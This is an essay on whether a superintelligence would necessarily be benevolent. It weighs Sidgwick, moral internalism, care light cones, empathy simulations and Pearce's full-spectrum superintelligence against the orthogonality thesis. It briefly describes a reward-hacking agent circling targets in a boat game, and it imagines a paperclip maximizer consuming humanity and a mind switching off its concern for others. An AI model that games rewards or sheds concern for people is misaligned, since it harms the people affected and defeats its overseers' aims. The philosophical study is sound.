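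Sidgwick thought common sense partly supported egoism. On the common-sense view, the difference between one person and another is "real and fundamental", and each person is concerned with how their own life goes in a way that they are not concerned with how other people's lives go. Sidgwick did not see how anyone could prove that a rational person must ignore this difference when choosing an ultimate aim.

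Sidgwick's student G. E. Moore thought Sidgwick had given up too easily. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore calls the rationality of egoism an "absurd conclusion" and complains that Sidgwick never defines what he means when he says a man's happiness is "for him all-important". Moore thought that if a man's happiness is good at all, it is simply good, and everyone has a reason to promote it. This may well be a good answer to an egoist who calls his own happiness good. The paperclip maximizer is harder to answer, because it need not call anything good. It makes paperclips without any theory of what is reasonable, so Moore has no contradiction to point out.

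Sidgwick's deeper problem was that he agreed with both the egoist and the utilitarian. He thought the duty to promote universal happiness was as certain as any axiom of arithmetic, but he also thought it irrational for a person to sacrifice their own happiness. Philosophers call this conflict the *dualism of practical reason*.

Sidgwick looked for ways to show that the two aims never really conflict, and one was to appeal to sympathy. He considered selfishness a terrible way to seek happiness, because selfish people quickly tire of their pleasures and miss the satisfaction of wider interests. Still, he was certain that for nearly everyone even the greatest possible sympathy would leave some conflicts, such as when duty requires someone to risk their life for strangers. Sympathy may even stop people from doing what would be best for everyone, because most people feel it much more strongly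 for their families than for humanity.

Another possibility was that God rewards people who do their duty, but Sidgwick could find no self-evident proof of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and his wife, Eleanor, spent years investigating the paranormal, partly hoping to show that people survive death, which they thought vital to morality.

Sidgwick described what would follow if nothing reconciled duty and self-interest. Reason would still favor duty whenever the two agreed. When they conflicted, practical reason would be "divided against itself" and would no longer motivate anyone either way, so the person would act on whichever non-rational impulses were stronger. In these cases Sidgwick's view is close to Hume's. A larger mind that had to choose between its own good and everyone else's would be kind only if its stronger non-rational impulses happened to be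 kind. How often it faced that choice would depend partly on how much it needed others.

More than a century later, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, tried to resolve the dualism in favor of impartiality. They were responding to the philosopher Sharon Street, who had argued that evolution gives us reason to doubt that our moral judgments track objective truths. They turned this kind of argument against egoism. Natural selection would make creatures care most about themselves and their relatives whether or not this was rational, so the fact that egoism seems reasonable is poor evidence that it is. Selection would not make creatures care equally about distant strangers, so people more probably came to believe in universal benevolence by reasoning.

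But evolution also explains why people think suffering is bad. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, it discredits this one too, and the impartial person no longer has a reason to relieve anyone's suffering. If the belief is still justified because it seems obvious after careful reflection, an egoist can defend caring for himself in the same way.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which takes its title from the earlier article, finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarianism, partly because of doubts about personal identity. Sidgwick had raised the same doubt. If a self is only a series of feelings, it is not obvious why I should now care more about later feelings in my series than about those in yours. This seems a better objection to egoism than the evolutionary one, because it challenges the egoist's reason for favoring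 himself, not just its origin. But even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that the egoist is mistaken, not that a mind that avoided his mistake would act differently.

### The argument that would make benevolence necessary

The missing link would be moral internalism. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considers an argument that uses it, along with three other challenges to the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. As Dung reconstructs the argument, it goes like this:

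1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
2. It is possible to know which ones are true.
3. A superintelligence would know them, because it would be better than humans at finding things out.
4. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motive to do it (moral internalism).
5. So a superintelligence would necessarily have a motive to do what it ought to do.

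Häggström's later "Tall Order" has much the same structure, but its last condition is stronger. He did not think the 2018 challenges succeeded and called them "far from conclusive".

Unlike Sidgwick's argument, this one leaves open what morality requires. If the true morality did not require benevolence, a mind could be necessarily moral without being benevolent. A machine that followed Kant, for example, might refuse to lie to people or kill them but care little whether they lived good lives. Hendrycks therefore adds a further premise, that it would be good for humans if AI systems acted on the true moral claims.

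Other moral theories might leave humans out. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they would have in it. Hendrycks observes that humans who try this rarely imagine they might be a cow, and AI systems might overlook humans in the same way. So the argument needs something like Sidgwick's principle as well as realism and internalism.

### How many philosophers accept the premises

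Dung reports answers from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. The answers come from metaethicists, who study what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. *Moral externalism* is the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motive to do it.

| View | Accept or lean toward it | Accept or lean toward the opposite view | Other |
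|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% (anti-realism) | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% (externalism) | 16.74% |

The argument needs both realism and internalism, and the table does not show how many metaethicists accept both. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be from about 7 percent to 41 percent. If the two views were unrelated, it would be about 27 percent (0.6535 × 0.4118). But Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, so the figure is probably lower.

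Hume's theory of motivation helps explain why the two views do not go together easily. Consider three claims:

- A moral judgment is a belief about a fact.
- A moral judgment can move a person to act without the help of any separate desire.
- No belief can do that.

Moral judgments cannot both be beliefs and motivate on their own if, as Hume thought, beliefs motivate only in combination with desires. Realists accept that moral judgments are beliefs about facts, so realists who agree with Hume have to be externalists, who deny that moral judgments motivate on their own. Internalists think that moral judgments do motivate on their own, and those who agree with Hume usually conclude that these judgments are more like desires than beliefs, which makes it hard for them to be realists. To accept both realism and internalism, a philosopher generally has to reject Hume's theory, as Sidgwick did.

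Even the 41 percent figure overstates support for the kind of internalism the argument needs, because many internalists accept only a weaker view. One such view is what Dung calls *conditional internalism*, which holds that moral judgments motivate only people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence would not be a psychologically normal human, and it might be excellent at planning without being practically rational in the sense these philosophers mean. Other internalists hold that the motive is always there but that something else can defeat it.

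A survey cannot settle whether any of these views is true, but it does suggest that nobody should be very confident that all of them are. *Superintelligence 9*, a page from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes someone who is inclined to think that moral beliefs motivate. He still recommends acting "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true, because he is uncertain and the risks are so large.

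### Dung's amoralist

Dung grants the strong version of internalism and argues that it still would not make a superintelligence moral, so his argument does not depend on the survey or on weaker versions.

His reply uses a familiar figure in metaethics, the *amoralist*, who understands morality very well but is unmoved by it. An example would be a professor who writes excellent papers on our duties to the poor and advises her friends wisely on whether to report a dishonest colleague, but never feels any inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Psychopaths may be real examples. Externalists think such people refute internalism, since they seem to make moral judgments without any motive to act on them.

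Internalists usually answer that the professor does not really make moral judgments. On one account, which Dung traces to the philosopher R. M. Hare, she uses "ought" as if it were in quotation marks, to mean what other people call obligatory. On another, she lacks full competence with moral words. On either account, she could still exist, write the papers and give the advice, but she would not mean what the rest of us mean by "ought".

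Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment and does not predict what moral knowledge will cause someone to do. Bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but a bachelor can still marry, and he then stops being a bachelor. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation. If strong internalism is true, it never sincerely judged that killing was wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

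The argument for a necessarily moral superintelligence therefore uses "know" in two senses. In the first, knowing what is right means being able to answer moral questions correctly. A very intelligent mind could probably do this, but so can the professor. In the second, it also means sincerely judging the action to be right, which according to internalism guarantees a motive. But nobody has shown that a very intelligent mind must know what is right in this second sense. Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through, and the argument from internalism seems to do something similar with "know".

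### Does full understanding include being moved?

A defender can reply that the professor does not fully understand morality. Someone who can explain exactly why a joke works but has never found anything funny seems to be missing something about humor. Similarly, someone who knows every fact about another person's pain but does not mind it may be missing how bad the pain is. A superintelligence would presumably understand everything as fully as possible, so it would have to be moved by others' pain. Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence is one version of this idea.

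Whether this helps depends on what the professor would be unable to do. Suppose first that the missing understanding makes no difference to her abilities, so she can predict what people will do and answer every moral question as well as anyone who cares. A machine with her understanding and a superintelligence's other abilities would still be a larger mind. It would be no safer if the defender denied that it fully understood morality.

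But the missing understanding might make a difference. Cruel acts have little in common physically. A slap, a silence, or a compliment in the wrong tone of voice can each be cruel. Perhaps only someone who minds cruelty can reliably recognize new examples of it. If so, a mind that did not care about people would misunderstand them, and could not become very good at predicting them without coming to care. This would be a serious challenge to the orthogonality thesis. Dung says a critic of the thesis has to show that certain abilities require certain final goals, or can't be learned without them. Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations share a root comes closer to showing this than the argument from internalism does.

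Cruel people are a problem for the defender, however. A skilled bully can find the one remark that will humiliate a particular child, even when he could not have found it by following a rule. He can do this because he recognizes cruelty so well. Even if he could have learned to recognize it only by being hurt himself, that would show only that he minds cruelty to himself.

Current AI offers some evidence too. Developers often train systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to get a high score from a formula the developers choose, called the *reward function*. Dung points out that systems can become excellent at maximizing almost any such score, including pointless ones. In a boat-racing game that Hendrycks describes, the system learned to circle the same three targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. It kept circling while it crashed into other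 boats and set itself on fire.

A racing game requires almost no understanding of other people, so this is weak evidence about a mind that understands them deeply. Dung leaves open whether developers could produce a superintelligence's much wider abilities with such a wide variety of reward functions. If they could not, those abilities would limit the goals it could have, and might require some form of concern for others. We would have to discover this by studying how minds learn, because it wouldn't follow from any definition of "moral judgment" or "full understanding."

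### The limiting case of a perfect mind

Richard Swinburne, in *The Coherence of Theism* (1977), argued that a God who knows everything and is perfectly free must also be perfectly good. Such a God knows which acts are good and which are bad, and Swinburne thinks that recognizing an act as good means recognizing a reason to do it. Humans often fail to do what they have most reason to do because of cravings or bad habits. Irrational influences like these don't affect a perfectly free being, so it always does what it has most reason to do.

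Stephen Law, in *The Evil-God Challenge* (2010), asks why it should be more reasonable to believe in a good God than in an equally knowledgeable and powerful evil one. Many people dismiss an evil God because the world contains so much love and beauty, but the amount of suffering in it does not usually make believers give up on a good God. They might say that God allows suffering so that people can freely choose to do good. A believer in an evil God could say that he allows kindness so that people can freely choose to do evil. Law's challenge is about evidence, and he allows that an evil God might be impossible for some other reason. If Swinburne is right, an evil God is impossible, but perfect freedom must be what excludes him, since Law's evil God has as much knowledge and power as the good one.

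Making a mind larger does not give it this freedom. A paperclip maximizer that becomes a thousand times better at planning still has the same goal. Swinburne might say that the goal is an irrational influence, and that a mind without it would act on the reasons that remain. This again assumes that reasons can move a mind with no desire to follow them. If Hume was right, removing the maximizer's only goal would leave it with no motive to do anything. Someone might build a mind that cared about acting on the best reasons, whatever they turned out to be, but they would be giving it that goal.

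Swinburne's God also avoids the conflict that troubled Sidgwick. An all-powerful being never has to sacrifice its own good to help anyone else, so self-interest gives it no reason to be unkind. A superintelligence would have much more power than humans but would still need electricity, materials and space for its machines, all of which people might be using.

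## Two models of a mind whose concern grows with its size

Two models of intelligence would, if correct, refute the orthogonality thesis, because both tie a mind's abilities to what it cares about. A team that includes a scholar of Buddhism and a biologist proposes that a mind grows by caring about more. In Pearce's model of full-spectrum superintelligence, a mind that fully grasps another creature's agony can't ignore it. Neither model depends on the claim that moral beliefs motivate those who hold them, so both avoid the dispute over internalism.

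### Measuring a mind by its goals

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, wanted a way to compare minds as different as those of bacteria, people and robots. They chose to compare them by their goals, and defined three terms:

- *Stress* is the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal state.
- *Care* is concern to relieve stress.
- *Intelligence* is the degree to which an agent can identify stress and find ways to relieve it.

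Stress in this sense doesn't require feelings. A bacterium short of sugar is under stress, and the team compares stress to the error score that engineers train an AI system to reduce.

An agent's *cognitive light cone* is the extent, in space and time, of the largest goals it can pursue. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains every later event its light could reach and every earlier event whose light could have reached it. A bacterium's cone covers the sugar around it and a very short stretch of time. A dog's is larger, but a dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. Humans can work for things that will happen after they die. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), a later paper that uses the same measure, extends the sugar example to humans, who can store sugar, buy more to bake a cake, or try to stabilize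 world food prices over the coming century.

As the sugar example also shows, the size of the cone measures how far a mind's goals reach, but not whether they are good for anyone else. Someone who spent decades trying to corner the world's sugar supply would need about as large a cone as someone trying to keep food affordable.

Doctor and colleagues use "care" so broadly that it covers goals of any kind. In one of their examples, the agent only plays chess, and the states it cares about are board positions, such as checkmates. A perfect player that could foresee every possible board would have a care cone covering all of them, but it would not be benevolent. By the same measure, the paperclip maximizer is one of the most caring minds anyone has imagined. Its stress is all the matter that is not yet paperclips, and its cone extends across galaxies and billions of years.

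The team also distinguishes an agent's *care light cone*, which contains the states it cares about, from its *physical light cone*, which contains the states it can reach from its present one and the past states that could have led there. Either can extend beyond the other. A chess player may want to checkmate with two rooks after losing both, and so care about a state he can't reach. He may also not see far enough ahead to consider a winning line that the rules allow. Similarly, someone can grieve over a famine in another century and walk past a neighbor they could easily help.

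Neither cone measures what a mind understands. The slaughterhouse designer understands the fear of cattle and could do more to reduce it, but it causes him no stress, so it is inside his physical cone and outside his care cone. Doctor and colleagues sometimes describe the care cone's boundary as what an agent cares about, and sometimes as what it could care about or represent. Anyone who treats these as the same will conclude that a mind that can represent more always cares about more, but only because they have stopped distinguishing the two.

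### How cells come to share their stress

The model has a better argument in biology, where self-concern can turn into something like concern for others. Many neighboring cells are connected by *gap junctions*, tiny channels that join their insides. Ordinarily one cell signals to another by releasing a chemical, which the other detects with its receptors. Gap junctions work differently:

1. An injury causes a surge of calcium in one cell.
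2. The calcium passes through the gap junctions into neighboring cells.
3. Nothing about the calcium shows which cell it came from, so a neighbor can't tell it from calcium released by an injury of its own.
4. Each cell therefore responds to its neighbor's injury as if to its own.
5. A cell that harmed its neighbor would undergo the same effects within seconds.

Doctor and colleagues say that the cells cooperate "not because the agents have become less selfish", but because the self has grown. Connected cells can also pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as building a hand with the right number of fingers. The process can reverse when cells lose these connections. The team describes cancer as a defection in which cells return to the concerns of single-celled life and treat the rest of the body as their environment.

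Self-concern can lead to cooperation in this way, but it would not necessarily do so in a larger mind. Suppose a superintelligence watches by satellite as a village floods. It may know far more about the villagers than one cell knows about another, but it also knows that the flood is happening to them and not to its own servers. The cells cooperate because they can't tell whose injury is whose, and a larger mind would presumably be better at telling than a smaller one.

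Joined cells also cooperate only as far as their junctions extend. A tiger's cells, for example, cooperate extremely well to kill a deer. A mind that grew by absorbing other minds might similarly be considerate toward all its parts but ruthless toward everything else.

*Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023) applies the ideas of stress, care and intelligence to technology, and describes humans and their machines as intertwined closely enough to be partners. But two parties can be intertwined without sharing any stress. A poultry farmer and his chickens depend on each other every day, yet he can be at ease while they are in distress.

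### Agents that could see hunger and agents that shared it

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used simulated agents to test whether seeing another's need is enough to make an agent help. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to the other agent, the Partner, which can do nothing. A fed agent has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming hungry at each step and then stays hungry until it gets food. If either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

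The Possessor learned by reinforcement learning. Its reward was any fall in its *drive*, a number that is low when it is fed and high when it is hungry, so drive is close to what Doctor and colleagues call stress. Yoshida and Man compared four versions:

| Version | Possessor sees whether the Partner is hungry | Partner's hunger adds to the Possessor's drive | What the Possessor learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
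| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, more than the Partner needed |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food selectively, when the Partner was hungry |

The Possessor helped only when it shared the Partner's hunger, and seeing the hunger only made its help more accurate. In two other simulations, agents moved around and carried food. In one of them, an injured agent could not move again until its partner fed it. Here too, agents helped each other only when one agent's distress affected the other's drive.

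The arithmetic shows what sharing adds. In the versions with affective or full empathy, the Possessor's total drive is

*D* = *D*(Possessor) + *w* × *D*(Partner),

where *w* is a weight that the researchers set at 0.5. An agent's own drive is about 0.05 when it is fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. Suppose the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor passes the food, it runs a 1 in 10 risk of going hungry itself, at an expected cost of about 0.29. But the Partner's drive falls by about 2.94, which reduces the Possessor's total by *w* times that amount, or 1.47. Looking only one step ahead, the Possessor does better by passing the food whenever *w* is above 0.1.

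If *w* is 0, passing the food never benefits the Possessor, however much it knows about the Partner's hunger. If *w* is 1, the Possessor counts the Partner's hunger exactly as much as its own, as Sidgwick thought a rational being should. If *w* is negative, the Partner's hunger makes the Possessor better off, and better information would only help it be cruel. A larger mind could estimate both agents' drives much more accurately, but this would not determine *w*.

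The result does not prove much about superintelligence, because the simulations used small networks with fixed rewards. Yoshida and Man also show by analysis that eating is always best for a Possessor that cares only about itself, so the first two versions could hardly have come out differently. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), likewise found reliable food sharing only when the agents' states were coupled. Still, the simulations give a clear example of how a mind can see suffering without giving it any weight. People easily miss this when they imagine a mind that sees everyone's suffering, because most of them already give others' suffering some weight and imagine that the mind does too.

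### The Bodhisattva vow

The largest care cone that Doctor and colleagues describe belongs to a Bodhisattva, who in Mahāyāna Buddhism is someone who vows to achieve awakening, including knowledge of all things, for the sake of every sentient being. Before taking the vow, a person might already care about things as distant as space travel many generations from now. Afterward, that person is committed to helping every being, wherever and whenever it lives. The team draws this as an ordinary human's physical cone inside a care cone with no limits.

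In the drawing, taking the vow doesn't immediately make a person better at planning. The team expects the person's mind to grow later, because helping everyone is an endless task in which each solution reveals new problems. They therefore recommend the vow as a design principle for AI, with engineers building agents that take on the stress of others and keep expanding what they care about.

In this account, care leads to intelligence, whereas the hopeful argument requires intelligence to lead to care. Learning Sanskrit enlarges your vocabulary, but many people with large vocabularies know no Sanskrit. Similarly, taking on others' stress might be an excellent way for a mind to grow, but some very large minds might have grown in other ways.

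Doctor and colleagues see the difference and ask whether the pursuit of knowledge would expand care. They imagine an agent that vows only to know everything. They think it might be too passive to get far, since a wish to know things includes no wish to change them, and they do not predict that it would become kind. They suggest that a mind may need care to become superintelligent. If they were right, every superintelligence would care, and the hopeful argument would be much stronger.

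But a curious mind may alter its surroundings to learn more. Physicists who wanted to know what matter is made of dug a 27-kilometer tunnel under France and Switzerland. A machine that wanted to know everything would have a use for enormous telescopes, particle accelerators and computers, and might take the Earth apart to build them.

The team also compares the Bodhisattva with someone who vows, "I shall subjugate everyone in time and space for my own pleasure". They argue that this goal is much smaller, though it sounds equally ambitious, because one person's wishes for pleasure, wealth and health are few and predictable, while a Bodhisattva has to learn what every different being needs. They are right that the tyrant's goal is easier to describe, but it might not be easier to achieve. A tyrant who wants to stay in power has to know what millions of people are planning, and his secret police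 may understand a dissident's hopes better than her friends do. A paperclip maximizer does not even have personal wishes that it could satisfy and then stop, because more paperclips always serve its goal.

The hardest comparison for the team is with Māra, a demon who tried to keep the Buddha from awakening. As they describe him, Māra wants to prevent the awakening of every being everywhere and wants nothing for himself, so his goal is as universal and as focused on others as the Bodhisattva's. They answer that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, while the Bodhisattva wants endless change. If so, the Bodhisattva has more to measure and more to do, and should be more intelligent.

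They offer this answer tentatively, and it does not seem strong. If beings keep finding new ways to awaken, Māra has to keep finding new ways to stop them. A slightly different Māra might want suffering to take endlessly new forms, and he would have as much to learn as the Bodhisattva. In any case, the team ranks Māra below the Bodhisattva but not below humans, so a malevolent mind could still be far more intelligent than any of us.

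Their advice to engineers suggests that they don't expect care to develop on its own. They want people to create only beings with a large capacity for compassion for others, and they call building agents that could take the vow "a profound challenge".

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, also treat care as something to build in. They propose designing AI around four ideas from Buddhism:

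- mindfulness, or continuous attention to its own inner processes
- emptiness, or holding its goals and beliefs as approximate and open to change
- non-duality, or not drawing a strict boundary between itself and others
- boundless care for all beings, without favorites

They found that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o did better on the AILuminate safety benchmark when prompts asked it to reflect on these ideas. This is mildly encouraging for designers, but a prompt can change a model's answers without changing its goals. A system that followed the second idea might also treat its care for others as approximate and open to change. This is presumably why Laukkonen and colleagues want all four ideas together, since boundless care is the only one that specifies what the system should want.

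### Would a mind without a self care about everyone?

Doctor and colleagues give another argument, in which understanding leads to concern. Many Buddhists hold that no single, lasting self exists. Someone who really understood this would lose any reason to give their own self special attention. According to the traditional accounts the team describes, such a person still sees apparent individuals but cares about all of them as naturally as they once cared about themselves.

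The reply to Worley on the page that reprints Pearce's argument makes a similar claim. A full-spectrum superintelligence would not believe in "Closed Individualism", roughly the view that each person is a separate subject who lasts from birth to death, so if it were rational, it would aim at the well-being of all sentient beings.

Losing a reason to favor yourself does not automatically give you a reason to help others. Someone who stopped believing in selves might care about everyone equally, or might stop caring what happened to anyone. Doctor and colleagues mention both possibilities when discussing how an agent should choose its goals. The agent could try to dissolve its goals, and its self with them, or enlarge them to improve other beings' lives. They recommend the second, but the discovery that there is no self seems compatible with either.

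The paperclip maximizer could also accept the doctrine of no-self without changing anything it does. It protects itself only because its survival helps it make paperclips, and when no other metal remained, it would willingly turn itself into the last few paperclips. A mind can therefore be entirely free of selfishness, which is one obstacle to benevolence, and still have no concern for anybody.

### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

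Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, relies on feeling where the other model relies on the size of goals. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Experiences are real. That someone is in pain is as much a fact about the world as the mass of an electron.
2. A mind that can't represent such facts is ignorant of a basic part of the world, so it is not a full-spectrum superintelligence.
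3. Part of what it is like to be in agony is that the agony matters. A mind that thinks someone's agony does not matter has therefore not represented it adequately.
4. A full-spectrum superintelligence represents every creature's experience adequately, with no bias toward its own.
5. So it responds to any creature's agony as it would to its own.

Pearce suggests that a full-spectrum superintelligence might respond to all the suffering it could reach as a person responds when their hand is in a fire. The person pulls it out without first having to work out how a fact about nerves could imply anything about what they ought to do.

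Pearce also avoids the mistake that Sidgwick found in Mill. He says that all individuals may want to be happy without all wanting everyone to be happy. Genghis Khan, for example, did not seek everyone's happiness. Sidgwick needed a self-evident principle to get from valuing one person's good to valuing everyone's, whereas Pearce's superintelligence comes to value everyone's good by feeling what it is like to be each person.

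Pearce does not see sociopaths with high IQ scores as counterexamples to his view, because IQ tests measure the ability to follow rules and find patterns but not the ability to understand other minds. A sociopath knows *that* his victim is in pain but does not fully know what the pain is like, somewhat as a person blind from birth can know that tomatoes are red without knowing what red looks like. Pearce attributes this to the "egocentric delusion", the impression that the world centers on oneself. Natural selection favored it, so everyone has it to some extent.

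This explanation works only if the sociopath is mistaken about something. He is mistaken if he thinks other people's pain is less real than his own. But he may understand that his victim's pain is just as real, and that his own is a small part of all the pain there is, and still care more about his own. That is an error only if there are facts about what every mind should care about, so the argument again depends on moral realism.

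Pearce thinks pain itself provides such facts. He doubts that it makes sense to say, "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter". That is a strange thing for someone in agony to say, but a cruel bystander who says "She's in agony, but it doesn't matter to me" is easy to understand.

### Can a mind know pain without feeling it?

Anyone who had a kidney stone last year can probably remember that it was terrible, describe where it hurt, and predict what they would pay to avoid another, without being in pain now. Pearce could say that a memory is a faded copy, and that an adequate representation would have to hurt. But a mind that wants to predict and manage people has to know what someone in pain will say, agree to, or give up. The information in a memory may be enough for that, even if the memory doesn't hurt.

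Pearce thinks a mind probably needs experiences to become much more capable than humans, and this is the most important part of his case. He argues that a machine with no experiences could not understand people from the inside. To predict them fully, it might have to calculate the behavior of every particle in their brains, which would take longer than the age of the universe. If he is right, such a machine would always be bad at dealing with humans, and they could outwit it.

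Some ways of predicting people require neither empathy nor particle physics. Pearce himself notes that nobody needs a theory of mind to predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today. He was writing in 2012, before large language models were trained on human writing. These models can often predict what a frightened or grieving person will say, though people disagree about whether the models feel anything. Pearce's doubts about computers also depend on a conjecture, which he says is not mainstream, that quantum effects in the brain bind separate sensations into one experience. He concludes that his argument "isn't decisive" and recommends agnosticism about whether machines will match human mind-reading in most situations.

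Even a mind that understands others through its own feelings might not be moved by theirs. In some of Yoshida and Man's simulations, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's state from an outward expression, something like a face. The same rule turned each agent's state into its expression. The Possessor learned to infer its own states from its own expressions, then used the same method to read the Partner's. It used the same machinery for itself and for others, as Worley said a superintelligence would have to for Pearce's argument to work. But to give it affective empathy, the researchers still had to add the Partner's estimated distress to its drive, again with a weight of 0.5.

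A further problem is that a mind that grasped every perspective would know the torturer's excitement as vividly as the victim's pain. If understanding a motive fully meant sharing it, this mind would want the torture both to continue and to stop, and would need some way to decide. Pearce would probably have it add up pleasure and pain, but then the pleasure of a large enough crowd of spectators could outweigh one victim's pain. Protecting the victim whatever the size of the crowd would require a different rule, which the mind would not get from grasping every perspective.

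### Feeling another's pain and shutting it out

Suppose a larger mind does feel everyone's pain. Pearce's example of the hand in the fire shows why this might not be enough to make it benevolent. Pulling your hand away relieves the pain but does not put the fire out. Similarly, someone upset by the suffering on a hospital ward can help the patients or go home, and going home is often easier.

A mind that could redesign itself would have more thorough ways to escape concern for others. It could dull or turn off its capacity to feel their pain. It could also keep its detailed models of suffering people from influencing its decisions, and consult them only for predictions. The Possessor in Yoshida and Man's simulation had no such choice, since it could only eat the food or pass it. Cancer cells come closer to having one, because they can lose the junctions through which their neighbors' injuries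 affected them.

How the mind would respond to other people's pain depends on its final goal. If the goal is to feel no pain itself, shutting out theirs may be the easiest way to achieve it. Shutting it out would achieve nothing for a mind whose final goal is that nobody should be in pain, and would make that mind worse at helping, so goal preservation gives it a reason to keep feeling. But a mind with this second goal is already benevolent. Shared feeling probably helps to produce that goal in creatures like us, but a mind could share everyone's pain and still have only the first goal.

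Pearce could answer that a mind would no longer be full-spectrum if it shut out others' pain. This is true, but the mind would still have all the technology it had built before then.

Pearce does not think that access to other minds would make present-day humans kind. If brain scanners one day let people read each other's thoughts, he predicts that most people would find it traumatic and that most relationships would "collapse in acrimony", because so many human thoughts are ill-natured. He also warns that oxytocin, a hormone associated with trust, can make people friendlier to their own group and less friendly to outsiders. In the long term, he hopes that people will engineer themselves to feel one another's pain and pleasure, but somebody who already cares would have to choose this, as with the Bodhisattva vow.

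### What the definition requires

Pearce gives a provisional list of what full-spectrum superintelligence involves:

- a unified picture of its surroundings
- a self, or something that does the same job
- the ability to take other minds' perspectives
- a standard for telling the important from the trivial
- the ability to explore and reason about many kinds of consciousness
- the kind of reasoning that IQ tests measure

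Pearce's argument depends heavily on the fourth item. He admits that people disagree strongly about what matters, but argues that pleasure and pain are nature's standard of importance. A machine that understood this standard and preferred paperclips would therefore fail his test, however good it was at everything else. He also says that a full-spectrum superintelligence grasps every perspective "and acts accordingly". Elsewhere he suggests, as one possible criterion for such a mind, that it spreads extremely valuable experiences across the cosmos. Unless Pearce makes the mind benevolent by definition, as this criterion does, he still has to explain why a mind that grasps every perspective must act on what it grasps.

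Such benevolence need not favor humans. Pearce leaves open whether the mind would convert all the matter it could reach into "utilitronium", a substance arranged to feel as much bliss as possible. Doing so might end intelligent life.

Pearce warns against underestimating the unfeeling "zombie" AI that his definition excludes. But he expects it to be clumsy with people, and if he is right, people might be able to stop it. Researchers could test whether it is clumsy without settling what it feels, by comparing how well it and humans with ordinary empathy anticipate and influence people.

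## Petersen's paperclip maker that must learn its goal

Pearce expects a mind to become kind by feeling what others feel. Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) describes a route to kindness that does not require a machine to feel anything. Petersen argues that any machine given a complicated goal would have to work out what the goal is, and that working this out might make it ethical. He calls himself a devil's advocate against Bostrom and tries to rely on principles Bostrom already accepts.

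The original thought experiment assumed that programmers could tell a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. Petersen first asks what would count as a paperclip. A staple might count, or a C-clamp, or a clip 20 nanometers long, or one so flimsy that it would snap at first use. A machine about to use up a planet has to decide such cases, even though an office worker never does. Programmers could settle some in advance, but many would remain. They could also show the machine a sample and tell it to make more things like that, but "like that" might refer to the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

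The case that matters most to humans is one in which the machine has turned all the paper in the world, and everyone who used paper, into clips. These clips look exactly like today's, but they will never hold anything together. If something must have some chance of being useful to count as a paperclip, the machine has made paperclips impossible. A machine that understood its goal this way would have a reason to keep paper and people around.

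Bostrom makes a similar point about human values. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it using mathematical operations and memory addresses. Philosophers cannot even agree on how to define it in words. Bostrom therefore proposes that a superintelligence learn such values. Petersen thinks a paperclip maker would have to learn its goal too.

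### Hume's dilemma

Machines often learn instrumental goals. The paperclip maker can try mining ore, see whether this leads to more clips, and give it up if it does not. Its final goal tells it whether mining was a success. Learning a final goal looks impossible, because a mind that changes its final goal either has a reason or does not:

- If it has a reason, the old goal must have fallen short of some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along.
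- If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. A blow to the head might also change what someone wants, but nobody would call that learning.

Petersen calls this *Hume's dilemma* because it leads to Hume's conclusion that beliefs cannot change a person's goals unless the person already has another goal.

Yet people seem to learn final goals. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge begins by valuing money and ends by valuing good cheer, and most readers think he has discovered something. He could have always wanted to be happy and merely found a better means, but "happiness" is so vague that finding out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from choosing a goal. *Specificationism* is the view that some practical reasoning works this way, by turning a vague end into a more definite one. Dung suggests that our final goals may instead be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody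 revises, including Scrooge.

Petersen sides with the specificationists. He thinks a mind can refine a vague goal by seeking *coherence*, which means making all its beliefs and goals fit together as well as possible. In his view, this standard has enough content to guide the mind but is too formal to be a goal itself, so it avoids the dilemma. For example, if one part of the maker's goal requires clips shorter than 20 nanometers and another part forbids them, the maker has to give up or amend one of them. If it learns that a material doesn't exist, it can no longer aim to make clips from that material. Its goal also affects its beliefs, by giving it reason to study metals but not most other things. It treats every belief and goal as open to revision.

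### From next Tuesday to everyone

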